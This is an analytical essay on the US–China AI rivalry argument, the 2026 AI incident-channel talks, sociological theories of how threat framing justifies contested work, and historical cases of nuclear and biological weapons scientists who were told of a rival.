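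The most advanced chip that China can buy from Nvidia under licence is the second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably "many years behind". Bessent has a reason to say that American policy is working, but the figures for Huawei's output that Anthropic cited in May support his assessment. That assessment is hard to reconcile with his dire warnings in September about a Chinese victory. A country many years behind in chips is not about to win a race that depends on them, though it could still cause great harm with AI.

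Chinese companies stay so close despite the chip shortage partly through efficient engineering, and partly through rented or smuggled chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation helps a company keep up with the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake because it depends on the leader building the stronger model first.

Stealing a model's weights could close the gap completely, but only after someone else has built the model. Copying and theft are therefore good evidence that China would soon have whatever America had, but much weaker evidence that China would have it first.

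Whether China would lead if democracies held back depends partly on how long they held back. If democracies gave up frontier AI for good, Chinese companies would probably reach AGI eventually, though with fewer chips and without American models to copy. If democracies delayed for a few months, China might catch up or move slightly ahead in models while remaining far behind in computing power. People often use evidence about giving up permanently to support claims about a short delay.

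### The same argument in Chinese

Chinese engineers also hear a patriotic story about AI. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American politicians called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that convinced Americans in 1957 that they were falling behind. Liu and Widder found that Xinhua, China's state news agency, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. Articles on its website described American chip controls as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry and praised Chinese companies for breaking through a "technology blockade".

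That story is about independence from foreign suppliers, whereas the American argument is that engineers must build superintelligence before a hostile power does. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by Transformer, sees little in China of the American belief that a single company or system will bring humanity into a new era. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered for DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. Liu and Widder studied official texts and online discussions, though, so their work doesn't show how Chinese researchers justify their jobs to themselves or to each other.

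A Chinese researcher could find the full argument for working on advanced AI in American documents. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies isolate its adversaries until they accepted its terms. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The researcher could reasonably conclude from these that America meant to use AI to dictate terms to China, and that China would be defenceless if its researchers refused to work on AI.

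An American can answer that a democratic victory would be better for the world. This is the rivalry argument's fourth premise, and the only one that prevents the argument from working equally well in both countries. But it won't persuade a Chinese researcher who thinks America would abuse its power. If Americans and Chinese each accept their own version of the argument, each side gives the other a reason to keep building advanced AI.

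### Whether talk of a race could start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story a "dangerous fiction" partly because he thinks it could come true. When American officials announce that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese leaders who had thought of AI mainly as an economic tool may begin to worry about American intentions and put more money and state control into advanced AI. Americans could then point to the new spending as proof that China was racing all along.

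Some evidence supports parts of this process. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Chip controls have also given China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and Xinhua has used them to argue that Chinese companies must innovate alone.

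But one participant's remark and some state journalism don't show that American talk has changed China's goals. American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017. If China still hasn't committed to superintelligence after nine years of such talk, the talk may have less influence than its critics fear. The AI systems themselves are likely to influence Chinese leaders more. When models can find software flaws and attack other companies' computers without human help, those leaders can see for themselves that advanced AI matters for security.

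So race talk probably does some harm, but it is probably not the main cause of competition. It could do the most damage while Beijing is still undecided, by weakening the officials and scientists who favour restraint. There are signs of support for restraint in both groups. The government's 2024 reform programme proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and in February 2025 leading Chinese scientists and policy experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with state support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke regret that the international network of such institutes has no Chinese members.

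### The talks of September and November 2026

In a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote that he saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China (Ferguson 2026). Three months later, the two governments agreed to a much smaller step, which Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September: warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Earlier that month, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

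Trump and Xi approved the idea at their three-day summit in Washington that week. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, begin a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

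Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping them under human control (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

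Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general appeal for human control but not the military pledge. The two leaders may well have agreed to it in private, but a promise that only one government has described in public is a weak basis for trust. EconoTimes reported that Trump also spoke against global AI rules at the summit, while Xi asked for closer coordination on safety.

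On the public record, America has been more reluctant than China to accept limits, but that doesn't prove that China would accept them. China is in second place and benefits if America slows down, so Xi has a reason to call for coordination whether or not he means it. A Chinese offer to let inspectors see its largest data centres would be much better evidence, but neither government has announced such an offer.

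The talks weaken the claim that China won't discuss AI safety with a rival that is holding it back. Washington announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting still went ahead. Shultz's objection that hostile policies would wreck any safety agreement therefore looks less convincing, although analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

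Both countries could keep every promise they have made so far and still race to superintelligence at full speed. A hotline requires them to give up almost nothing, and a military that keeps a human in charge of each attack can still seek the most powerful AI in the world. An agreement to slow down would require each government to give up something it values and to trust that the other had done the same. The hotline could help a little with that trust, because a government that admitted to a serious incident would be giving its rival useful information despite the embarrassment. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

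## How a threat to the nation can turn contested work into duty

Believing that China is racing to superintelligence may change how a researcher sees a job at an American AI company, whether or not the belief is true. Social scientists have long studied how people come to see harmful or disreputable acts as acceptable, and sometimes as admirable. Their subjects were mostly governments, young offenders, soldiers and people with unpopular jobs, so the idea that their theories also apply to AI researchers is a guess that needs testing.

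### Naming the threat

Securitisation occurs when someone presents an issue to an audience as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, and the audience accepts it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional view that security is about survival, but asked how people come to see an issue as a matter of life and death. They asked this about economic, environmental, political and social issues as well as military ones.

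The process begins with a speech act, a statement that performs an action as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's examples of betting, making a promise and naming a ship, all of which people can do by saying the right words. An official who calls AI leadership a question of national survival asks listeners to stop weighing it as they would weigh farm subsidies or road building. If they agree, they may accept secrecy, enormous spending or risks they would normally refuse.

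An audience may also reject the claim that the nation is under threat. *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* uses the term "securitizing move" for a speaker's attempt to present something as a security threat. The attempt becomes securitisation only once the audience accepts it. *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?*, published by E-International Relations, likewise notes that speaking the language of security doesn't guarantee success. Treasury Secretary Bessent made a securitizing move when he warned about a Chinese victory, but Washington's looser chip controls suggest that even his own government was only partly convinced. AI researchers are a separate audience, and they may reject a warning that senators accept.

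The speaker also has to name something worth protecting. Buzan and Wæver call this a "valued referent object" in a later definition quoted by Stritzel (2007). In the argument about rivalry with China, it might be America, the democracies together, or free people everywhere. An Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, may feel little duty to protect American power but a strong duty to protect democracy.

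A threat can be socially constructed in this sense and still be real. Even during an invasion, someone has to persuade the country to mobilise.

### Keeping a rule and finding an exception

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) tried to explain why teenagers break laws they believe in. Many young offenders felt guilty when caught, admired honest people and refused to steal from friends. This led Sykes and Matza to doubt the view, held by many sociologists of the time, that young offenders lived by a moral code that reversed respectable society's.

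They pointed out that most moral rules have exceptions. A soldier may kill an enemy in combat, but not after the enemy surrenders. They argued that offenders stretch such exceptions to cover themselves. An offender may deny that he was responsible, deny that anyone was hurt, or say that the victim deserved it. He may call the people who condemn him hypocrites. Or he may appeal to higher loyalties, as a boy does when he says he must "always help a buddy" even if that means breaking the law. The boy still accepts the law, but he thinks another obligation matters more.

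A researcher can treat a professional rule the same way. If her field holds that nobody should build a system they can't control, she can agree but say that protecting democracies from a dictatorship matters more for now. Her critics then can't easily shame her by repeating the rule, because she never rejected it.

The boy's loyalty is easy to dismiss because his group is smaller than society. The researcher is loyal to a country much larger than her profession, which sounds more respectable. But a critic who fears human extinction will think she has made the boy's mistake on a larger scale, by putting one country ahead of everyone else. This may be why advocates such as Aschenbrenner say they are serving all of humanity.

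Sykes and Matza also thought that such reasoning often comes before the act and makes it possible, whereas others had treated it mainly as an excuse invented afterwards. If Sykes and Matza are right, the rivalry argument could bring people into frontier AI who would otherwise have stayed away.

### When the work becomes a source of pride

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) argues that people usually avoid cruelty because they would despise themselves for it. Bandura calls the ways they escape this self-condemnation moral disengagement. One way is moral justification, which means presenting harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose. Armies turn ordinary people into soldiers without changing their personalities or moral standards, by teaching them to see killing as a fight against oppressors or a way of saving humanity from subjugation.

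In advantageous comparison, people justify their conduct by comparing it with something worse. Bandura's example is the Vietnam War, whose destruction looked smaller to Americans who believed they were saving the Vietnamese from "Communist enslavement". This defence depends on judging that gentler options won't work and that the enemy would cause more suffering than one's own side does. A supporter of racing makes the same judgements by saying that China would break any agreement and that Chinese superintelligence would be worse than the risks of an American one.

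Both judgements are forecasts, and Bandura warns that people make such forecasts badly. Those who already favour force tend to rate the threat as more serious. Comparisons with the past can also mislead people. In an experiment he cites, people were asked how America should respond when one country threatened a smaller one. They wanted stronger intervention when the crisis resembled Munich in 1938 than when it resembled Vietnam. Talk of a new Manhattan Project could have a similar effect, since that project produced a working weapon and America won the war.

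Bandura considers the combination of moral justification, comparison and sanitised language the most powerful means of moral disengagement. Together they replace guilt with self-approval, so people work hard at the task and take pride in doing it well.

But Bandura was writing about massacres, executions and torture. His theory starts from conduct that is clearly wrong, while people dispute whether frontier AI work is wrong. He mentions that philosophers developed just war principles because force is sometimes right, and a soldier in a just war may reason much as a soldier in an unjust one does. So a researcher who thinks in these ways isn't necessarily mistaken.

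A sense of heroism does not always make people careless. *Hero or Victim* (Choi, 2025) reports three studies of people whose jobs require them to harm some people for the good of society. Those who kept a kind of moral account to justify the harm were more likely to see themselves as heroes, which in turn made them more willing to support restitution for the people they had harmed and to be open about their work. An AI researcher who felt like a defender of democracy might likewise accept more scrutiny, though Choi studied other jobs.

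### How people in tainted jobs defend them

Sociologists use the term "dirty work" for jobs that many people find disgusting, demeaning or immoral. In *How can you do it?* (1999), Ashforth and Kreiner tried to explain why people in such jobs often think well of themselves. They argued that stigma pushes workers into a close group whose culture helps them see the job more favorably. Workers can reframe the job by giving it a new meaning. In an example from Business Psychology, an animal control officer talks about protecting children from rabies. Workers can also recalibrate, changing the standard so that a small benefit counts for a lot, or refocus on the pleasant parts of the job, such as good pay or interesting problems. And they give less weight to outsiders' opinions.

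The rivalry argument is mainly a form of reframing. Ashforth and Kreiner's *Contextualizing Dirty Work* describes stories that workers tell to make tainted jobs respectable, including stories of critical service, self-sacrifice and heroism. A researcher defending democracy can tell all three. Events can also change a job's reputation even when the work stays the same. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American firefighters look much more heroic, and a serious Chinese attack using AI could do something similar for AI researchers.

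A job is harder to reframe when people think it is immoral. *Dirty Work and Dirtier Work* (Ashforth and Kreiner, 2014) argues that people tend to see jobs like rubbish collection as "more necessary than evil" and morally tainted jobs as "more evil than necessary". Someone who accepts the rivalry argument may move frontier AI from the second group to the first while still thinking it just as dangerous. They might then treat researchers as many societies treat soldiers. *Dirty heroes* (Rapp et al., 2024) observes that governments need soldiers but the public often prefers to keep them at a distance.

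Well-paid, prestigious work can still be stigmatised. Many people look down on what defence lawyers and lobbyists do, for example. Ashforth and Kreiner think a "critical mass" of critics is enough to create a stigma, even if those critics are a minority.

Swedish arms workers are the closest comparison in this research. Jensen and Sandström (2016), in *Dirty work as seriality*, interviewed five employees of a large arms company, twice each. The employees said that the company protects people and borders. One woman, who worked in marketing, found it easier to talk about her job once she came to see the company as defending people and obeying the law. The argument seems to have done less to persuade her friends and parents. Her friends still called her "the gun dealer", she avoided discussing the job with them for fear of losing them, and her parents were "not too proud".

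She had picked it up by listening to colleagues justify their work, but she seldom discussed the criticism openly with them. None of the five described the close, supportive group that Ashforth and Kreiner expected. Five people at one company can't show what is typical, but their accounts show that a person can use a patriotic defence without belonging to a group that rehearses it.

### From accepting blame to returning it

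Countries respond to disapproval too. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigma to states and describes three responses. Germany accepted after the Second World War that it had done terrible wrong, and it worked to regain other countries' trust. Austria accepted the standard it was judged by but denied having fallen short of it. Cuba treated other countries' disapproval as a source of pride.

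A researcher has the same choices. She can accept the criticism and leave, or change what she works on. She can reject it by saying that reckless AI development is wrong but her company is careful. Or she can take pride in what her critics condemn. Adler-Nissen calls this last response counter-stigmatisation, and when it succeeds, the accusers start to look like the wrongdoers. The rivalry argument makes this response possible because it gives her grounds to say that her critics are endangering free people.

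How the accused respond to shaming depends on whether they share their critics' values and how strong they are. A country that shares those values is more likely to want the critics' acceptance, while a powerful country may feel able to ignore them. A well-paid researcher whose government praises the work is in a similarly strong position. Critics also need enough people on their side. *When Stigmatization Fails* argues that disapproval of Russia after its 2014 annexation of Crimea did not deter further aggression partly because other countries didn't stay united and committed or impose serious enough consequences.

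Many people neither accept nor fight a stigma. *Stigmatisation in international relations* adds evasion as a fourth response. The Swedish marketing worker evaded strangers' questions about her employer by giving the initials of its parent company. They usually dropped the subject rather than admit they had never heard of the company.

### The four steps together

None of these theories covers the whole path from a foreign threat to a personal duty, but together they suggest a sequence:

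1. Someone names a threat to the nation, and the researcher accepts it.
2. The researcher comes to see building AI as defence against that threat.
3. Refusing to build AI then looks like harm to one's own side.
4. Blame moves from the people who build AI to the people who object.

Each step requires more than the one before it. Someone can believe that China is dangerous but think that better computer security is the right defence. The work becomes a duty only at the third step, since a person can see AI work as defence without thinking that everyone able to do it must, just as a soldier needn't blame a nurse for not enlisting. Objectors lose their standing only at the fourth step. Someone who thinks refusal does some harm may still respect it, as many democracies respect conscientious objectors in wartime.

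Ruth, a hypothetical university researcher, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A frontier company offers her four times her salary to help make its next model more capable. She would enjoy the work, but she thinks such models may one day escape human control, and her former supervisor considers these companies reckless. If she took the job for the money and the interesting problems, she would expect his disapproval and feel she partly deserved it.

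A friend at the company then tells her that China will reach superintelligence first unless the best American researchers help. Ruth finds this convincing. Her new job would have a purpose she admires, and staying at the university begins to feel selfish. When her supervisor objects, expecting her to defend her choice, she asks him what he would do about China, and he has to defend his own choice instead.

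Ruth could have asked how her friend knew what Beijing wanted, or whether she could help more by testing models or guarding them against theft. She might also have noticed that the company had many other candidates for her job. Her friend may have good answers to all these questions, but Ruth has little reason to ask them, because the first answer she heard lets her take a job she already wanted.

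### Four predictions

If the sequence is accurate, advocates will call refusal to work on AI disloyal or harmful. If they defended the work as useful or permissible, they would reach only the second step. Amodei's claim that holding back would hand AI to authoritarian states fits this prediction. The prediction would be wrong if most advocates treated refusal as a private choice.

People should also blame researchers less for the same work when they do it for defence than when they do it for profit. A fair test would change only the purpose and keep the system, the risk and the pay the same. One of the Swedish arms workers thought critics objected most to selling weapons to poor countries, which is hard to present as defending Sweden. That is one employee's impression. The purpose may also matter less with AI, because a critic who expects a system to escape control has little reason to care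 why it was built.

The third prediction is that if the rival disappears, people will leave the work or find new reasons for it. If Ruth learned that China had given up on superintelligence and agreed to inspections, she could quit, or she could say that America needs AI to cure cancer or to stay ahead of some other country. If she carried on without giving a new reason, she probably never needed the argument about China. The history of weapons scientists whose enemy disappeared offers a test of this prediction.

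Finally, objectors will attack the threat itself. If a critic tells Ruth that superintelligence is dangerous, she will answer that China is dangerous too, so the critic has to argue that China isn't racing or that its victory wouldn't be so bad. Ó hÉigeartaigh did this when he called the race story a "dangerous fiction". But Tegmark's objection to the entente strategy was about controlling AI, so he didn't need to dispute the threat from China. Some critics warn of a larger threat, that superintelligence could kill everyone. This is also a securitising move, with humanity in place of the nation. If objectors mostly argue this way, the fourth prediction is at best half right.

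### Whether the duty is real or a cover

A simpler explanation for all this is that the rivalry argument may be correct. If China would otherwise dominate the world, and Ruth's help would make a real difference, refusing would do harm and she would have a duty to take the job. The four predictions would mostly hold in that case too, so confirming them wouldn't show that anyone had been fooled. Honest advocates would say that refusal is harmful, fair-minded people would blame defence work less, some researchers would leave once the danger had passed, and critics would question whether the danger existed.

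Or Ruth may have wanted the money, the puzzles or the prestige all along, and brought up China only when her supervisor complained. In that case the argument affects her reputation and perhaps her conscience, but not her choice.

Some evidence would help to separate sincere duty from a cover:

| Evidence | Duty drives the choice | Duty covers other motives |
|---|---|---|
| When the person first gave the reason | Before choosing the job | After taking it, or once criticised |
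| Who hears the reason | Friends and colleagues as well as critics | Mostly critics and officials |
| A job that would help democracies more but pays less | Often takes it | Seldom takes it |
| News that China is further behind | Becomes more willing to slow down | Finds another reason to keep going |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Someone may learn about the threat only after joining a company, where people know more about the technology. A person with several sincere reasons can lose one and reasonably stay for the others. Motives are also often mixed, and Ruth might have accepted the job only because she had both the salary and the argument. The most useful records would be private letters or messages from before she accepted, when she had less need to impress anyone.

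Guilt is another possible clue. Sykes and Matza thought that people who fully believe they are right respond to punishment with indignation or a sense of martyrdom, as conscientious objectors did in the world wars. If Ruth feels guilty when her supervisor criticises her, she probably still accepts some of his rule. But she could feel guilty and still be right, just as a general may grieve for the dead after ordering a necessary attack.

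Ruth may also face no stigma. Sykes and Matza accepted that some offenders are so cut off from law-abiding people that they need no excuses. If all Ruth's friends work in AI and her neighbours admire her, she may talk about China only because the subject interests her. Testing this would first require measuring how much disapproval researchers face, and from whom.

Evidence about motives can't settle whether the rivalry argument is true, since a researcher can be self-interested and right about China, or sincere and wrong. Whether Ruth has a real duty depends on whether the argument's five premises hold, whether racing would serve democracies better than proceeding carefully or seeking an agreement, and how hard she would be to replace.

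## What weapons scientists did when told of a rival

Physicists and biologists have faced choices like Ruth's before. Several times in the twentieth century, governments told them that an enemy was working on a terrible weapon and asked them to match it. Some later learned that the enemy had given up or had never started, so their careers are a rough test of the prediction that people who lose a rival will leave the work or find new reasons for it. Much of the evidence, though, comes from memoirs and interviews produced decades later, when the scientists had reputations and consciences to protect.

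### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt that his own side was betraying an ally.

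Rotblat stayed on the Manhattan Project for another nine months. He explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project long before, and he asked to go home. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

Rotblat learned from conversations, some years later, why colleagues who had also joined the project because of Germany stayed on. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, these groups together were a minority,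 and most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The prediction holds only in part. The people who talked about Japan replaced one enemy with another. But curiosity was hardly a new reason in 1944, since it had probably attracted physicists to the project from the start. An article in Physics Today attributes much of their persistence to inertia, because they had come so far and were eager to see the result. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that they started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

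Some Manhattan Project scientists may not have known in 1944 that Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. They all knew by May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, but they still tested the bomb in July. In June, a month before the test, scientists still working at the project's Chicago branch sent the Secretary of War the Franck Report, which examined the consequences of using the bomb.

Leaving was unpleasant for Rotblat, though it didn't ruin him. Security agents had compiled a dossier claiming he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could refute it easily, because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The head of intelligence conceded the dossier was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He had to pretend he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. On the way home, a box containing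 all his research notes and letters disappeared from a train.

His colleagues are harder to judge because the ban kept Rotblat from putting his case to them, and nobody knows how many would have followed him. He spent the rest of his career on medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons, yet forty years later he admitted that he might work on them again in a similar situation.

### The hydrogen bomb on both sides

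The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, responded by reviewing its whole programme, with particular attention to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It also asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

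In October 1949, all eight members present at a meeting of the General Advisory Committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and impossible to use without killing vast numbers of civilians. Six members thought nobody should ever build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted America to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

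The six answered the objection that the Russians might build one. They said American work on the bomb wouldn't deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians used such a weapon, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi agreed about retaliation and added that America could probably detect a foreign test even without inspections.

The scientists accepted that the Soviet Union was dangerous and disputed only whether this weapon would help against it. In the same report, they asked for more atomic weapons suited to the battlefield and suggested that the United States might need to produce more nuclear material.

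President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of America's weapons laboratories, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right.

Some of the opponents then decided to take part. Bethe had declined to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but agreed after the Korean War broke out in June 1950. Fermi helped with the calculations at Los Alamos that summer, less than a year after calling the weapon evil. The war probably mattered, but other things had changed too. Truman had decided to go ahead with the project, so scientists could no longer hope to stop it by refusing. Early in 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam also found a design that looked likely to work, which made the physics more attractive and a Soviet bomb easier to imagine.

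At a 1954 hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, the government's lawyer questioned him about the 1949 report. Oppenheimer had to concede that he had signed a statement opposing the whole programme and not just a crash effort, according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*. He lost the clearance, and both his advice and his past links with communists counted against him.

Andrei Sakharov began working on a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948. In memoirs quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he says that nobody asked whether he wanted the job, but that the energy he brought to it was his own. He enjoyed the "superb physics" but says he could have found another interesting problem, and that his main motive was "the inner certainty that this work was indispensable". In an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books,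 he adds that he had no doubt that a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for the global balance of power.

Sakharov later called his position in those years practically a mirror image of Teller's. Teller, who had pressed American leaders to build the bomb, spoke of defence against communism, while Sakharov spoke of peace and national security. But Sakharov noted that Teller, unlike him, had to oppose the prevailing view and risk ostracism by his colleagues. So having a Soviet rival did not fully protect Teller from other scientists' disapproval, though some of their hostility came from his testimony against Oppenheimer in 1954.

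Sakharov also describes how he stayed certain, even though he knew a good deal about Stalin's crimes and prisoners did almost all the construction work for the Soviet bomb. He had given so much to the cause that he was unwittingly creating "an illusory world" to justify himself. His reason was sincere at the start, and he needed it more as he invested more in the work.

Sakharov began to object to parts of the work long before he left it. From 1957 he felt responsible for the fallout from nuclear tests, which he believed would cause thousands of deaths or injuries for every megaton exploded. In 1962 he tried to stop a large test that he considered useless and threatened to resign. The minister replied, "We're not holding you by the throat," and the test went ahead. *Patriotic Work*, in the London Review of Books, describes Soviet leaders hugging him at a Kremlin banquet the same year and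 thanking him for his patriotic work, which they said was helping to prevent a new war. He remained in secret research until 1968, when his book on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad and officials removed him. He then took a less senior and much worse-paid job.

Sakharov's memoirs call for some caution. He says, for example, that he thought of using a giant nuclear torpedo against enemy ports and was ashamed when an admiral called the idea atrocious. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* points out that Stalin had endorsed such a torpedo in 1952, so the story is better evidence of Sakharov's conscience than of what happened.

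Andrei Sakharov never concluded that building the bomb had been wrong, though he became unsure whether the balance of terror had kept the peace. His view of his own country changed much more. He first saw the Soviet state as a model for the future, then came to think all governments were about equally bad, and finally compared the Soviet Union to a cancer cell. By his own later judgement, he had spent twenty years arming the worse side. He had sincerely felt it was his duty, but he could not tell from that feeling which side deserved the weapon.

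The case partly supports the argument for racing. The Soviet project had begun before Truman's decision, and Soviet leaders needed no persuading to continue, so American restraint alone would probably not have stopped it. But the committee had allowed for that possibility, and its argument about retaliation would hold even if the Soviet Union built the bomb.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

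In 1972 governments agreed on a treaty banning biological weapons, whose use they called "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The Soviet Union signed and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Ken Alibek, a physician, became second in command of Biopreparat, the civilian agency that ran much of the programme. He told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (Alibek, 1999).

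*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes a 1988 meeting at which Alibek and three colonels worked out how quickly they could load missiles with anthrax. They congratulated one another on a productive session. Alibek doesn't remember considering at all that they had sketched a plan to kill millions of people. For a long time he saw no contradiction between this work and his oath as a doctor.

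Kanatjan Alibekov explained his work by saying he had strongly believed that the United States had a secret programme too (Frontline, *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*). In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected the American sites and found them abandoned. He also knew that Soviet intelligence had no information about any others. He reported that there was no American programme, left the army in January and gave up his remaining posts in February. He later told The Independent that he had spent 17 years doing what he should not have done.

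The discovery that his rival didn't exist may not be why he quit. The Soviet Union broke up during the same weeks, which gave an officer from Kazakhstan other reasons to leave a Russian programme. He also told the story after moving to America, where people would think better of a man who had acted on a mistaken belief than of one who had simply enjoyed his career. He had reason to enjoy it, since he was paid as well as a government minister and had risen past older colleagues. When Frontline asked why Soviet scientists had tried to make smallpox worse by altering its genes, he said that once you have a weapon, the next step is to develop a more sophisticated one. He didn't mention America's supposed programme.

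Others in the system had reasons to keep believing that the rival programme existed. Before the inspection, a Soviet general told his subordinates in the delegation that he would fire them if they found no evidence of an American programme. He was later promoted. According to Alibek, colonels who had run the weapons facilities became generals and kept running them. Alibek told RFE/RL that after he returned to Kazakhstan he came under intense pressure to resume weapons work, and that he had to emigrate when he refused.

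Critics can also be too sceptical about a rival. In *Science and the Military* (1988), published by the magazine Science for the People, the biologist Jonathan King argued that American charges of Soviet treaty violations, including an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, were probably meant to justify new American research. Alibek confirms the Sverdlovsk accident and says it killed 65 to 100 people. King was helping to organise a pledge by biologists not to work on biological weapons, which more than 200 scientists signed within a few months. His mistake about Sverdlovsk didn't undermine the pledge, because an American weapons programme would have broken the same treaty.

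### The pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan asked the country's scientists to devise a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed "Star Wars". It had advantages over the hydrogen bomb, since the Soviet missiles certainly existed and its stated aim was to protect people. From 1985 its research office also offered universities large sums. "People go where the bucks are," said the office's director, James Ionson.

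Many physicists refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). According to Physics Today, a young researcher, David Wright, and a graduate student, Lisbeth Gronlund, started a pledge at Cornell University and joined with two physicists at the University of Illinois who had a similar petition. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. In the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, they called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and warned that scientists who took its money would lend it their institutions' prestige.

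In October 1985, signers at Princeton reported that 75 percent of the physics faculty had joined the pledge (NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students supported it, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By early 1988, Science for the People counted more than 7,000 American signers, including 57 percent of the faculty at the 20 highest-rated physics departments and at least half the faculty in each of 112 science and engineering departments. In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in 30 departments signed a similar pledge, Physics Today reported.

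Petitions attract people with strong views, so a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists is better evidence of what the profession thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of SDI, paid for the poll, but an independent company carried it out.

| Question | Percent | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong direction? | 54 yes | 29 no |
| Should America deploy it? | 23 yes | 62 no |
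| Should America do basic laboratory research on it? | 77 yes | 21 no |
| Could the Soviets develop effective countermeasures? | 83 yes | 11 no |

The physicists weren't hostile to defence in general. More approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, and nearly half approved of Reagan's overall performance. They opposed SDI mainly because they doubted it would work and thought it would speed up the arms race. Their respect for the rival added to their doubts, because a capable enemy could defeat the shield. Many also supported laboratory research, so the pledge went further than they wanted to go.

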